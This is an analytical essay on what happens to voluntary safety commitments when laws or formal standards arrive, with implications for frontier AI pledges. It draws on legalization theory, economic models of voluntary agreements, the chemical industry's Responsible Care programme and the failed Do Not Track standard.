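# What happens to voluntary safety commitments when formal standards arrive, and what it implies for frontier AI

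## Legal force and ambition: how to tell whether a commitment was strengthened or lost

Voluntary safety commitments are promises that firms make about their own conduct when no law requires them to. Firms may promise, for example, to test their products in a certain way, report accidents or let outsiders inspect their work. Governments often rely on such promises while a legislature or standards body writes a rule, and generally expect the rule to replace them once it is ready. This change is now under way for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), as lawmakers begin to turn AI companies' pledges into legal duties.

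Turning voluntary commitments into law makes them enforceable, but the law may keep only some of them, such as three out of ten. Whether safety gains or loses therefore depends on both how binding the commitments are and how much they require, which are easy to confuse.

### Codes, standards and laws

Soft law usually means rules and promises that set expectations of conduct but that no court will directly enforce. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, include codes of conduct, principles, guidelines and standards. They also apply the term to insurers' conditions for coverage and the ethical conditions that researchers must meet before publishing. Soft law can therefore have serious consequences without a court, as when a laboratory cannot get insurance.

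Hard law consists of the statutes that legislatures pass and the regulations that executives adopt. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists firms, non-profit groups, industry associations and standards organisations as the writers of soft law, so firms often help draft the codes they will have to follow.

A voluntary code is a written set of commitments that firms may choose to sign or follow. A formal standard is either a specification adopted by a recognised standards body or a requirement set by a law or regulator. A technical specification binds nobody on its own, but it acquires legal weight when a statute refers to it, for instance by making it compulsory or by treating firms that follow it as having met a legal duty. A provisional code is a voluntary code meant to serve until a formal standard or a law replaces or absorbs it.

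The best-known argument for making voluntary commitments instead of waiting for a formal standard comes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, and *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) sets it out at length. Binding agreements are hard to reach because parties who know they will be held to every word bargain fiercely and slowly. More parties, greater doubt about the facts, and a more uneven split of gains and losses all make agreement harder. A non-binding text is easier to agree on. It also lets parties who disagree compromise on looser wording or exceptions, and change course as they learn.

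Non-binding agreements are also attractive because they start quickly. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, contrasts this with treaty negotiations such as the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which took eight years.

A provisional code can also serve as a trial. Wallach and colleagues point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding when the United Nations adopted it in 1948. A later treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, turned ideas that the declaration had only sketched into legal obligations. But Abbott and Snidal thought that soft law was sometimes a "way station" to harder law and often preferable on its own terms, so a code's voluntary status is not evidence that anyone intends to replace it.

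### Three dimensions of legalization

"Binding" and "non-binding" are crude labels. Abbott and Snidal, writing with three other scholars of law and politics, proposed a finer scheme. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe rules along three dimensions:

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that a breach has legal consequences.
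- Precision is the extent to which the rule defines without ambiguity the conduct that it requires, allows or forbids.
- Delegation is the extent to which the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rule.

A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on obligation, precision and delegation, because it is binding, states a number, and has courts and agencies to apply it. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is also binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is vague about what it prohibits, yet it works as hard law because courts have spent decades filling in the meaning. Technical standards are near the soft end of the scale because they are precise but have little obligation or delegation behind them.

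Drafters can move a text along these scales without changing its title, so a reader can't judge a commitment's strength only by checking whether the document is law. The International Monetary Fund's Articles of Agreement are a binding treaty, but one article obliges members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Many arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

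Some lawyers deny that legal force comes in degrees. For them a text either binds or it does not, and "soft law" is a contradiction in terms. Shaffer and Pollack think the two camps focus on different stages. A judge deciding a case must rule one way or the other, but negotiators can beforehand make the text more or less binding in practice. Transitions from codes to laws are mostly a matter of drafting, so a scale of legal force is more useful for studying them.

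Abbott and colleagues' definition needs some adjustment for rules about firms. They deliberately left out enforcement by a coercive sovereign because almost no international institution would pass that test. National regulators can and do fine companies, so the measure here should include penalties. Legal force therefore means how binding a commitment is, judged by the legal duty (whether one exists and how clear it is), outside checking, and the penalty for a breach.

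Precision counts only insofar as it makes the duty clear, and a precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. If motorists normally drive at 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 40, the vague instruction slows them more than a precise limit of 55 would.

### Why hardening and erosion are not opposites

The scheme deliberately leaves out the content of a commitment. Abbott and colleagues write, "We regard substantive content and legalization as distinct characteristics," and observe that a declaration with no legal force could have exactly the same content as a treaty. Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) treats legality as a yes-or-no matter, but it also separates the form of an agreement from the depth of what it requires.

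The other quantity to measure is ambition, which is how much safety a commitment requires, judged by the practices it covers, how demanding they are and how many firms it binds. Hardening is a gain in legal force, and softening is a loss of it. Erosion is a loss of ambition, while a rise in ambition is called a ratchet if the level does not later fall back. Legal force and ambition are separate scales, so a commitment can harden or soften while its ambition rises or falls.

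| | Ambition rises | Ambition falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal force rises** | Hardening with a ratchet, if the rise lasts: the law requires more than the code did | Hardening with erosion: the law enforces a reduced list |
| **Legal force falls** | Softening with higher ambition: a demanding pledge takes the place of a modest law | Softening with erosion: a weaker pledge takes the place of a law |

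One scale can also change without the other. The rules on whaling changed in substance over the years, while their level of legalization stayed about the same. Protection of the ozone layer became stronger on both scales. A 1985 convention bound states to little beyond general language, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed, binding rules.

There is some reason to expect binding commitments to be less ambitious than non-binding ones. Governments that care about keeping their word set binding targets well within what they expect to achieve. Raustiala found this pattern in European environmental agreements. Non-binding pledges to cut pollution in the North Sea were far more ambitious than the binding commitments on the same subject. A binding protocol on nitrogen oxides required states only to freeze their emissions, while some of those states made a non-binding pledge to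 cut theirs by 30%. The pledge appears to have led them to cut more than they otherwise would have, but the evidence is only suggestive because the states that volunteered were presumably the readiest to cut. However, governments later turned North Sea pledges into binding commitments, so a commitment can gain legal force without losing its ambition.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, make the opposing argument that the more an agreement requires, the more a party gains by cheating, and the heavier the punishment must be to deter it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's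 assumptions, but the general relationship is hard to dispute.

If the argument applies to firms, demanding pledges with no penalty are the most likely to fail when keeping them becomes burdensome. The two positions differ on whether anything short of a penalty can make a party keep a demanding promise. Raustiala suggests that regular outside review can, at least sometimes, because the non-binding agreements that worked best tended to have it.

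### A worked comparison

An invented case shows how the two scales combine. Suppose an industry has a voluntary code of ten commitments, and 40% of the firms keep each of them. A law then replaces the code. It makes three of the commitments legal duties, and 90% of the firms comply with each. The other seven lapse, and firms stop doing what they required.

The compliance rate has more than doubled, which is the figure a minister would quote. The number of commitments that the average firm actually keeps has gone the other way:

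Before: 10 × 0.40 = 4.0

After: 3 × 0.90 = 2.7

By this count, the industry does about a third less than it did under the code. The transition is hardening with erosion, and both the written requirements and the industry's conduct have weakened.

The count treats all ten commitments as equally important, but they rarely are. If the three that became law are the ones that prevent serious accidents, each should weigh more. If each of the three counts *w* times as much as each of the other seven, the total is 0.40 × (3*w* + 7) before the law and 0.90 × 3*w* after it. The total is higher after the law if *w* is greater than about 1.9.

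| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All ten count equally | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| The three legal duties count double | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| The three legal duties count five times as much | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| All ten count equally, and 40% of firms go on keeping the other seven | 4.0 | 5.5 |

So a fairly modest judgement about importance reverses the conclusion about conduct, but not the one about ambition. If a text drops seven commitments that had any value, it requires less than it did, however important the remaining three are. Anyone defending the law has to argue that better compliance with those three was worth losing the other seven.

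The result depends as much on the last row of the table as on the weights. Firms may continue practices that the law left out, from habit or because customers expect them. With equal weights, the law comes out ahead if as few as 19% of firms do this. Anyone judging a real transition therefore needs to check whether firms still follow the commitments the law left out.

An average per firm also doesn't show how many firms the rule covers. If 100 firms had signed the code, together they kept 400 commitments. A law that covers only the 50 largest yields 135. A law that covers all 100 and another 100 that had never signed the code or done any of the ten yields 540.

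### What makes real comparisons difficult

Real cases do not come with clear figures like 40% and 90%. A firm's signature shows what it has promised, but its compliance rate measures only how its conduct compares with that promise. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a rival district that has kept up its support for music. Because she finds similarly few in both, she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her own district may have switched to easier pieces.

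For most of their history, international whaling quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect but the quotas had almost no effect on catches. Even that compliance record was partly false, because the Soviet Union appears to have exceeded its quotas and falsified its figures. Low compliance can also obscure progress. Los Angeles violated American air quality limits for decades, yet the number of days on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999.

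The orchestra problem is probably worse for voluntary codes than for statutes. Firms choose which codes to sign, much as states choose which treaties to join, so both can pick ones they already satisfy. A legislature can impose a rule on firms that would never have agreed to it. High compliance with a law may therefore be better evidence of changed behavior than equally high compliance with a code, unless the firms got the law written around their existing practice.

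No one can observe what firms would have done if the rule had not changed, and compliance can have other causes. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several of its successor states met their environmental commitments perfectly because their factories had closed. Occasionally, a rule change does allow a real comparison. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months, which suggests that the old limit had restrained a few drivers even though most ignored it.

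An analyst usually has to estimate the baseline. Downs and colleagues propose using either the situation when the parties signed or a projection of the earlier trend. The choice can determine whether the law counts as an improvement. If compliance with the invented code had been falling and would have reached 20% by the time the law took effect, the fair comparison is 2.0 commitments under the code against 2.7 under the law, so the law was an improvement even with equal weights.

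Finally, some loosening is justified, because people who write rules early, with little evidence, will include some that turn out to be useless. Part of the case for soft law is that its authors can correct such mistakes more easily than a legislature can. Dropping a test that detects nothing leaves everyone as safe as before, so that commitment should have had a weight of zero in the arithmetic above. But firms that would like lighter rules also have a motive to conclude that the current ones are useless. A claim that a rule is useless is more believable when the evidence came before the proposal to loosen it, and when that evidence concerns the particular practice that was dropped rather than the general burden of regulation.

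## Why firms sign voluntary codes, and how the threat of regulation sets their level

Part of what a voluntary code requires usually pays for itself. Customers, staff and investors may prefer a company that pollutes less, so the company would make some effort without any code. Economists who study voluntary agreements mostly ask why firms do more than this, even when the extra effort costs more than it earns. A common answer is that the firms expect a law to cost them even more.

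The European Commission negotiated agreements with the European, Japanese and Korean car makers' associations to cut carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) argue in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* that the threat of legislation usually drives such agreements in Europe and Japan. American agencies more often set the goals themselves and invite firms to meet them.

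### The price of avoiding a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describe the bargain with a simple model. A regulator and a firm negotiate over a level of effort, such as how much pollution the firm will remove. If they agree, the firm makes that effort and no law follows. If the talks fail, the legislature imposes a fixed requirement with some probability, and otherwise the firm does nothing extra. The firm therefore accepts a voluntary level if:

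cost of the voluntary level ≤ probability of a law × cost of the legal requirement

Suppose the cost equals the square of the effort, so the legal requirement of 10 units costs 100. If the probability of a law is 0.5, refusing to sign has an expected cost of 50, and the firm accepts any level up to the square root of 50, or 7.07 units. If the probability is 0.2, the expected cost is 20 and the limit is 4.47 units.

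These limits are higher than the average effort legislation would produce, which is 5 units at a probability of 0.5 and 2 units at 0.2, because each extra unit costs more than the one before. Doing 5 units for certain costs the firm 25, while an even chance of 0 or 10 units costs it 50 on average, so the firm will agree to more than 5 units to avoid the risk of having to do 10. If every unit cost the same, the firm's limit would equal the expected legal level. A voluntary scheme may also let firms use cheaper methods than a law would, and a saving of a fifth would raise the limit at a probability of 0.5 from 7.07 to 7.91 units.

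There is also a minimum level of effort that the regulator should accept. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 20 to the public and passing a law costs the regulator nothing. Ten units then bring a benefit of 200 at a cost of 100, and this net benefit of 100 is the largest possible. An even chance of a law requiring ten units is therefore worth 50 on average. A voluntary code that is certain to deliver 2.93 units is also worth 50, so the regulator should refuse any code with a lower level.

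| Probability of a law | Expected legal level | Lowest level the regulator accepts | Highest level the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 5.53 | 8.94 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.93 | 7.07 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.06 | 4.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An earlier version of the work, Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), showed that with a single firm there is always some deal that benefits both sides. Bargaining power determines where in the range the agreed level falls. If the odds of legislation are even, a regulator who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will ask for 7.07. The firm then pays 50, the same as its expected cost without a deal, and the net benefit to society rises from 50 to about 91. An industry that can dictate terms will offer 2.93, which costs it less than 9 instead of 50 and leaves society no better off than waiting to see whether the law passes.

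So a voluntary code can be more ambitious, on average, than the law it replaces, or much less ambitious. A stronger threat of regulation raises both the lowest and highest levels that firms and the regulator might agree on, but a regulator who bargains badly under a strong threat may still get less than one who bargains well under a weak threat.

If the threat disappears, the firm's limit falls to zero and it makes only the effort that pays for itself. Suppose a firm signed up to 7.07 units when the probability of a law was 0.5, and an election then cuts that probability to 0.1. Keeping the promise still costs 50, but the expected cost of breaking it is now 10. The firm will want to leave unless its departure would revive the threat, and it would accept no more than 3.16 units in a renegotiated code. Breaking the promise saves money if the firm agreed to recurring work such as yearly inspections,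 but saves little if it has already bought cleaner equipment.

The model assumes that the firm keeps its agreement. Most voluntary agreements are not legally binding, so Glachant (2004) dropped that assumption. The revised model also lets the polluter lobby the legislature. An agreement then never reaches the best level for society, though it sometimes does better than the quota that a lobbied legislature would pass.

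A law threatens the whole industry, but each firm decides alone whether to sign. If the signatures of 99 firms are enough to keep the law away, the hundredth would rather save its money by staying out. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely, though it does not always prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that had to meet a joint target or face an emissions tax, and found that some firms would still have reason to take part while the others stayed out. A code may therefore be stable even if many firms have not signed it.

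### Acting early to keep a law away

Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of a law as outside the firm's control, but Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start by observing that firms can change it. Campaigning for a law is expensive. If firms improve their conduct beforehand, the public has less to gain from a law and may decide not to campaign.

Suppose that consumers must spend 80 to organise and win the law from the previous example. If firms have done nothing, the law is worth 200 to consumers, so they campaign and gain 120 after costs. The firms pay 100. If the firms first make 6 units of effort voluntarily, consumers already have a benefit of 120. The law would add only 80, which is what the campaign would cost, so they don't campaign. The firms pay 36 instead of 100, and consumers are no worse off.

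In this example, pre-emption raises welfare even though firms make 6 units of effort instead of 10 and no law binds them, because nobody has to pay for the campaign. Critics who object only that the code is weaker than the law would have been still need to explain why the saving doesn't make up for it.

Voluntary codes can leave consumers worse off. Consumers may overestimate what the firms are doing and so decide not to campaign. If the firms announce 6 units and deliver 2, consumers get a benefit of 40, when a campaign would have left them with 120. The people most affected by the harm may also be different from those who would have campaigned. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models regulators, activists and firms, shows that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

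Fleckinger and Glachant describe another case, where the firm acts early and a regulator would otherwise have negotiated a tougher agreement. In their model, the regulator chooses how hard to push for a law. Effort the firm has already made leaves less to gain from a law, so the regulator pushes less. Suppose, in the example above, that obtaining a law with probability *p* now costs the regulator 100*p*². If the firm has done nothing, the regulator does best to aim for a probability of 0.5. The firm does best to make about 3.5 units of effort first, after which the regulator aims for only 0.21.

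| | Firm does nothing first | Firm first makes 3.5 units of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a law | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Net benefit if the regulator can only legislate | 25 | 62 |
| Net benefit if the regulator can dictate an agreement | 91 | 80 |

Early effort by a firm helps society when legislation is the only alternative, because some improvement is then certain and the regulator spends less on the law. It harms society when the firm and regulator would otherwise have reached an agreement, because it weakens the threat of legislation that gave the regulator leverage. The highest level the firm would accept in negotiations falls from 7.07 to about 5.5.

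On these figures, society does better without agreements if the industry can dictate their terms. The industry then has no reason to act early, and the deal leaves society with a net benefit of 25, compared with 62 if agreements are ruled out. Fleckinger and Glachant likewise conclude that the case for forbidding agreements depends on who has the bargaining power.

There is some evidence that firms respond to the threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was, and found that American firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership rose. However, places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution, and who could influence a firm without any prospect of a law. The result fits the theory, but it would be more convincing with a measure unrelated to local tastes,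 such as the progress of a bill.

### Whether modest codes reduce the demand for law

For pre-emption to work, the people who might demand a law have to notice the voluntary effort and want the law less because of it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used experiments to test whether information about firms' voluntary environmental programmes changed how much government regulation voters, activists and officials wanted. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped recruit the activists.

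Relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. This is more surprising for activists and officials, who know more about the subject than most voters and might have been expected to discount a modest promise. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

That last finding changes the free-riding problem. If a code does much less to calm the public when a few firms stay out, the signers have a strong reason to bring those firms in, most obviously through a trade association that can make the code a condition of membership. The finding also suggests that wide participation is ambiguous evidence of a code's ambition. More firms are bound, but they may all have joined because the requirements were low.

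These experiments establish cause and effect better than a comparison of real industries could, because chance, rather than the firms' choice, decides who hears about a programme. But they measure what people want shortly after hearing about it. Legislatures act over months or years, and in that time opponents can point out the programme's weaknesses and an accident can undo its effect on opinion.

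### Responsible Care

If a code can calm the public without changing what firms do, the firms with the most to hide should be keen to sign it. The American chemical industry provides a good test. Its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

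Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes set procedures for firms to follow but not results to achieve. One of them required the "ongoing reduction" of waste without naming an amount, so a firm could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

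King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. Their sample had 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Because large factories emit more than small ones, they also estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year, and scored every factory by how far it was above or below that figure. They counted a firm as improving if its factories' average score fell from one year to the next.

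The firms that joined were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals. They were also dirtier than other firms of their size in the same branch, and tended to work in dirtier branches. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year, with controls for size, visibility and initial emissions.

King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that membership made firms worse. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, membership was still associated with worse performance, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the fairly few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The analysis explains only a small part of why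 some firms improved and others did not. But the finding that members did no better than non-members is fairly secure, at least for toxic emissions. The study did not measure accidents, worker safety or how customers handled products, which the codes also covered.

Responsible Care may still have achieved something. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. A general fear of regulation would also have reached both groups, and comparing them cannot detect an effect they share. The comparison also cannot show whether Congress would have passed stricter laws without the programme.

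The nuclear industry's equivalent did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research that attributes a large reduction in accident risk to the institute. It had the backing of a federal regulator. Twice it gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A plant that broke the industry's rules could therefore face government action on its own, whereas a chemical firm that ignored Responsible Care faced only the risk, shared with the rest of its industry, of a stricter law. Nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition between them, so the regulator may not fully explain the better result.

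By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The code gained outside checking without becoming law, after researchers had used compulsory public data to show that it was not working. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credited their research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Few industries have to publish the kind of data the researchers used, so a similar code elsewhere could fail for years before anyone could prove it.

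### Codes as preparation for law

The opposing view is that voluntary codes make laws more likely. Legislators are often reluctant to require something no firm has tried, because they don't know what it costs or whether it works. A code gives them tested wording and examples of firms that have complied and stayed in business. An industry that has followed a practice for three years will also struggle to argue that the practice is impossible. The North Sea pledges followed this pattern.

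A code also changes which laws its signers want. A firm that already makes 7.07 units of effort spends 50 on it. A law requiring 7.07 units would cost that firm nothing more and would make its free-riding competitors spend the same, so the firm has good reason to support it. A law requiring 10 units would cost the firm another 50, so the firm will probably keep opposing it.

There is evidence that news of companies changing their practices can also raise public support for a law requiring those practices, perhaps because people learn from it that there is a problem worth regulating. The effect varies with people's political orientation. This does not necessarily contradict Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about regulation much stricter than what the firms were doing. A code may well make it easier to pass a law that matches it and harder to pass a stricter one.

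The order of events cannot settle the argument. Firms sign codes when they think a law is likely, so codes will often precede laws even if every code delays the law that follows. And if a code prevents a law altogether, the case will be missing from any study that starts with laws and looks back for their origins. Other observations are more useful:

| What to observe | If codes pre-empt law | If codes prepare the way for law |
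|---|---|---|
| Bills already under discussion when firms sign | They stall or become weaker | They advance, using the code's wording |
| Signers' lobbying | They cite the code as a reason not to legislate | They ask for a law that binds non-signers |
| Officials' use of the code | They cite its existence | They cite data on its costs and results |
| Firms' conduct after the threat fades | Costly effort declines | Much of the effort continues, because firms have found it workable |

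The first row is probably the most informative, because a bill drafted before the code shows what legislators wanted at the time. If the eventual law requires less than the bill did, the code may have led legislators to settle for less, even though the law has more legal force than the code. Bills also get weaker for other reasons, such as lobbying or a change of majority, so the best comparison is with a similar bill in a place or industry where firms had no code to offer.

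## When the promised standard is never agreed: Do Not Track and the US privacy bill of rights

In February 2012 the American online advertising industry promised to honour Do Not Track, a browser setting that lets users ask websites not to track them. Nobody had yet agreed what a website should do in response. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, was working on this, but gave up in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted what it produced.

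Do Not Track is a browser setting that adds a line reading "DNT: 1" to the headers, the short lines of text a browser sends when it requests a page. Most pages also load material from third parties that the user did not choose to visit, such as advertising networks, and the browser sends them the header too. Fielding and Singer (2019) acknowledge in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* that the signal alone does nothing for a user's privacy. The header blocks nothing, so any protection depends on what the recipient does.

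### The pledge and its conditions

*Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on What Base Text to Use* (Schunter and Swire, 2013) traces the idea to a 2007 paper in which ten consumer groups called for a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the list that lets Americans refuse telemarketing calls. On 1 December 2010, the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the main American privacy regulator, proposed a browser setting instead. The staff complained that the industry's self-regulation had been "too slow" and had not protected people adequately.

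W3C's working group started on 8 September 2011 with a charter that ran only to the following July. On 14 November, W3C (2011) published first drafts of two documents, one specifying the signal and the other setting out what a website had to do to comply with it.

The pledge came on 23 February 2012, at a White House event on privacy. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade associations, said it expected its members to be able to act on browser signals within nine months. According to a White House statement quoted by W3C (2012), companies were "committing to use Do Not Track technology from the World Wide Web Consortium".

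The industry understood the promise more narrowly. The next day Zaneis (2012), general counsel of one of the associations, told the working group that the alliance had not agreed to any standard that differed from its own principles. The alliance would only connect the browser signal to its existing opt-out, which stopped targeted advertisements but let companies collect data for purposes such as market research and product development.

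The pledge also had conditions, which Mastria (2013) read out to a Senate committee in *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards*. It applied only if users received an explanation of what the setting did, including that companies might still collect some data, and turned it on themselves. It did not apply if a browser maker or anyone else turned the setting on for them.

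### The dispute over defaults

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal unless the user turned it off. The Digital Advertising Alliance (2012) objected the same day. On 9 October its *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* told members that they need not honour a signal set automatically by any browser. Mastria later objected to Firefox too. Its users had to tick a box to send the signal, but its maker, Mozilla, had not explained that some data collection would continue. The nine months ended in November 2012, and the industry had not put the pledge into effect.

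The objection to Microsoft's default was reasonable. A signal that a browser sends for everyone does not show what a particular user wants, and the working group agreed in June 2012 that browsers should not send it by default. Recipients also could not tell deliberate signals from automatic ones, because the header is the same in both cases, and antivirus programs and wireless routers could add it too. But users had not chosen to be tracked either, and the industry did not think that tracking needed a deliberate choice.

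The number of signals mattered at least as much as who had sent them. Critics counted fewer than 2 million users of the alliance's opt-out by April 2013, out of a US population of more than 300 million. That July, Zaneis told the working group that 20–25% of users were already sending the Do Not Track signal and that the industry expected the figure to approach 50%. The industry had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but this was "no longer tenable".

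If each user who opted out cost the industry about the same amount, these figures imply that keeping the promise had become at least thirty times as expensive as the opt-out it extended. Segerson and Miceli's model suggests that firms facing such a rise in cost may try to leave or renegotiate. The industry tried to renegotiate through its new proposal to W3C.

### The dispute over "tracking"

The working group's June 2013 draft defined tracking broadly, as keeping or using data after a page had loaded if the data could be associated with a particular user or device. Third parties could keep such data only for a list of permitted uses. The alliance proposed limiting the definition to the record of which sites or pages a person had visited.

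Suppose someone with the signal turned on reads several pages about off-road vehicles. Under the alliance's text, an advertising company could turn those visits into an interest score, delete the page addresses and keep the score attached to a cookie that identified the browser. It could then use the score to show the person advertisements for off-road vehicles. None of this counted as tracking, because the addresses were gone. Aleecia McDonald, a former co-chair of the group, objected that the text placed fewer restrictions on companies than the alliance's existing opt-out.

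In March 2012 the FTC said that an effective system should go beyond ending targeted advertisements and stop companies collecting data about people's behaviour for any purpose that did not fit the context in which people had provided it. The two sides therefore disagreed about the purpose of the standard as well as its wording.

Privacy advocates, Mozilla and researchers at Stanford had suggested a compromise in which advertisers would target groups of at least 1,024 people with similar interests, using cookies that contained too little information to identify anyone. The industry was open to targeting groups but insisted on keeping the identifying cookies. Advocates would not accept an industry plan to limit the storage of browsing histories, because companies would still have kept the full histories for years for security and accounting.

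On 15 July 2013 the co-chairs, Matthias Schunter and Peter Swire, rejected the alliance's proposal and kept the June draft as the basis for further work.

### Who could stop the standard

The industry lost the July decision under the group's consensus rules, which shows that those rules did not give each side a veto. W3C pointed out in *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track* that "consensus does not mean unanimity". According to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016), the group's decision policy let chairs choose the option that attracted the "least substantiated objections".

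The advertising industry could still refuse to adopt the standard. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* explains that no company is legally required to follow a W3C standard, even one it helped to write. Outvoting the advertising companies achieved little, because a Do Not Track standard would have been useless without them. Browser makers had similar power, because they could decline to send the signal or send it in a way that the group had ruled out. Privacy advocates had less power, because they could only withhold their approval, which the industry wanted but could do without.

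The alliance left on 17 September 2013. In its letter, Mastria (2013) complained that after two years the group had not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent, and accused Swire of abandoning W3C's procedures. Swire (2013) replied within hours that the group had spent more time on the alliance's text than on any other proposed change. But Swire, who had already stepped down, also saw no workable path to a standard that both sides would actively support.

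The group then polled its members on whether to continue. Privacy Laws & Business' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt* reports that 43 responded and 66 did not. A small majority of respondents wanted to continue in some form, although nearly half had no confidence in the process. Consumer Watchdog's *Do Not Track Talks Will Continue Over Objections* records that privacy advocates and advertising groups both voted to disband, but the chairs carried on. The following June, Associations Now (2014) reported that the alliance had asked W3C to drop the work.

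The group still finished its texts after the alliance left. The compliance document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across different contexts and then keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. It allows third parties to collect data without consent for billing, security, debugging and limiting how often someone sees the same advertisement, but not for market research or product development. These requirements were still demanding, but hardly any companies were willing to follow them, so the standard had almost no effect in practice.

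W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", as Jia (2019) wrote in the closing notice. Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser the next month, according to the University of Oxford (2020). By then the signal could even harm privacy slightly, since websites could combine it with other browser details to recognise a user.

The delay mostly helped the advertising industry, which could keep tracking while the talks went on and argue that legislation was unnecessary. In April 2013, with a Do Not Track bill before the Senate, Mastria testified that self-regulation was the appropriate approach and that the alliance's programme already met the bill's goals. But the delay also carried a risk for the industry, because browser makers could block trackers without anyone's agreement. Justin Brookman, one of the new co-chairs, warned in 2013 that they might do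 so if the talks failed. Apple began restricting tracking cookies in Safari in 2017, and Mozilla blocked many of them by default in Firefox two years later.

The industry had never promised to follow whatever W3C decided, and it stopped treating the pledge as applicable well before the W3C group closed, so the standard's failure does not fully explain why the pledge lapsed. The missing standard did make this easier, because nobody could show that a company had broken its promise without an agreed meaning for the signal. A code that has to serve until a standard arrives, such as the EU's code for general-purpose AI, avoids this problem only if its own text is clear enough to apply.

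### Global Privacy Control and California law

California later gave a different browser signal legal force. In 2013 the state had required websites only to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents a right to stop businesses from selling their personal information. Regulations that took effect in August 2020 then required businesses to treat a browser signal as a request to stop those sales. Two months later a group of publishers, browser makers and researchers launched Global Privacy Control, a header that sends that request.

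The legal duty therefore came before the signal, whereas with Do Not Track the signal came first. Businesses could argue about the details of the new header, but they could no longer avoid the duty by refusing to agree on a standard.

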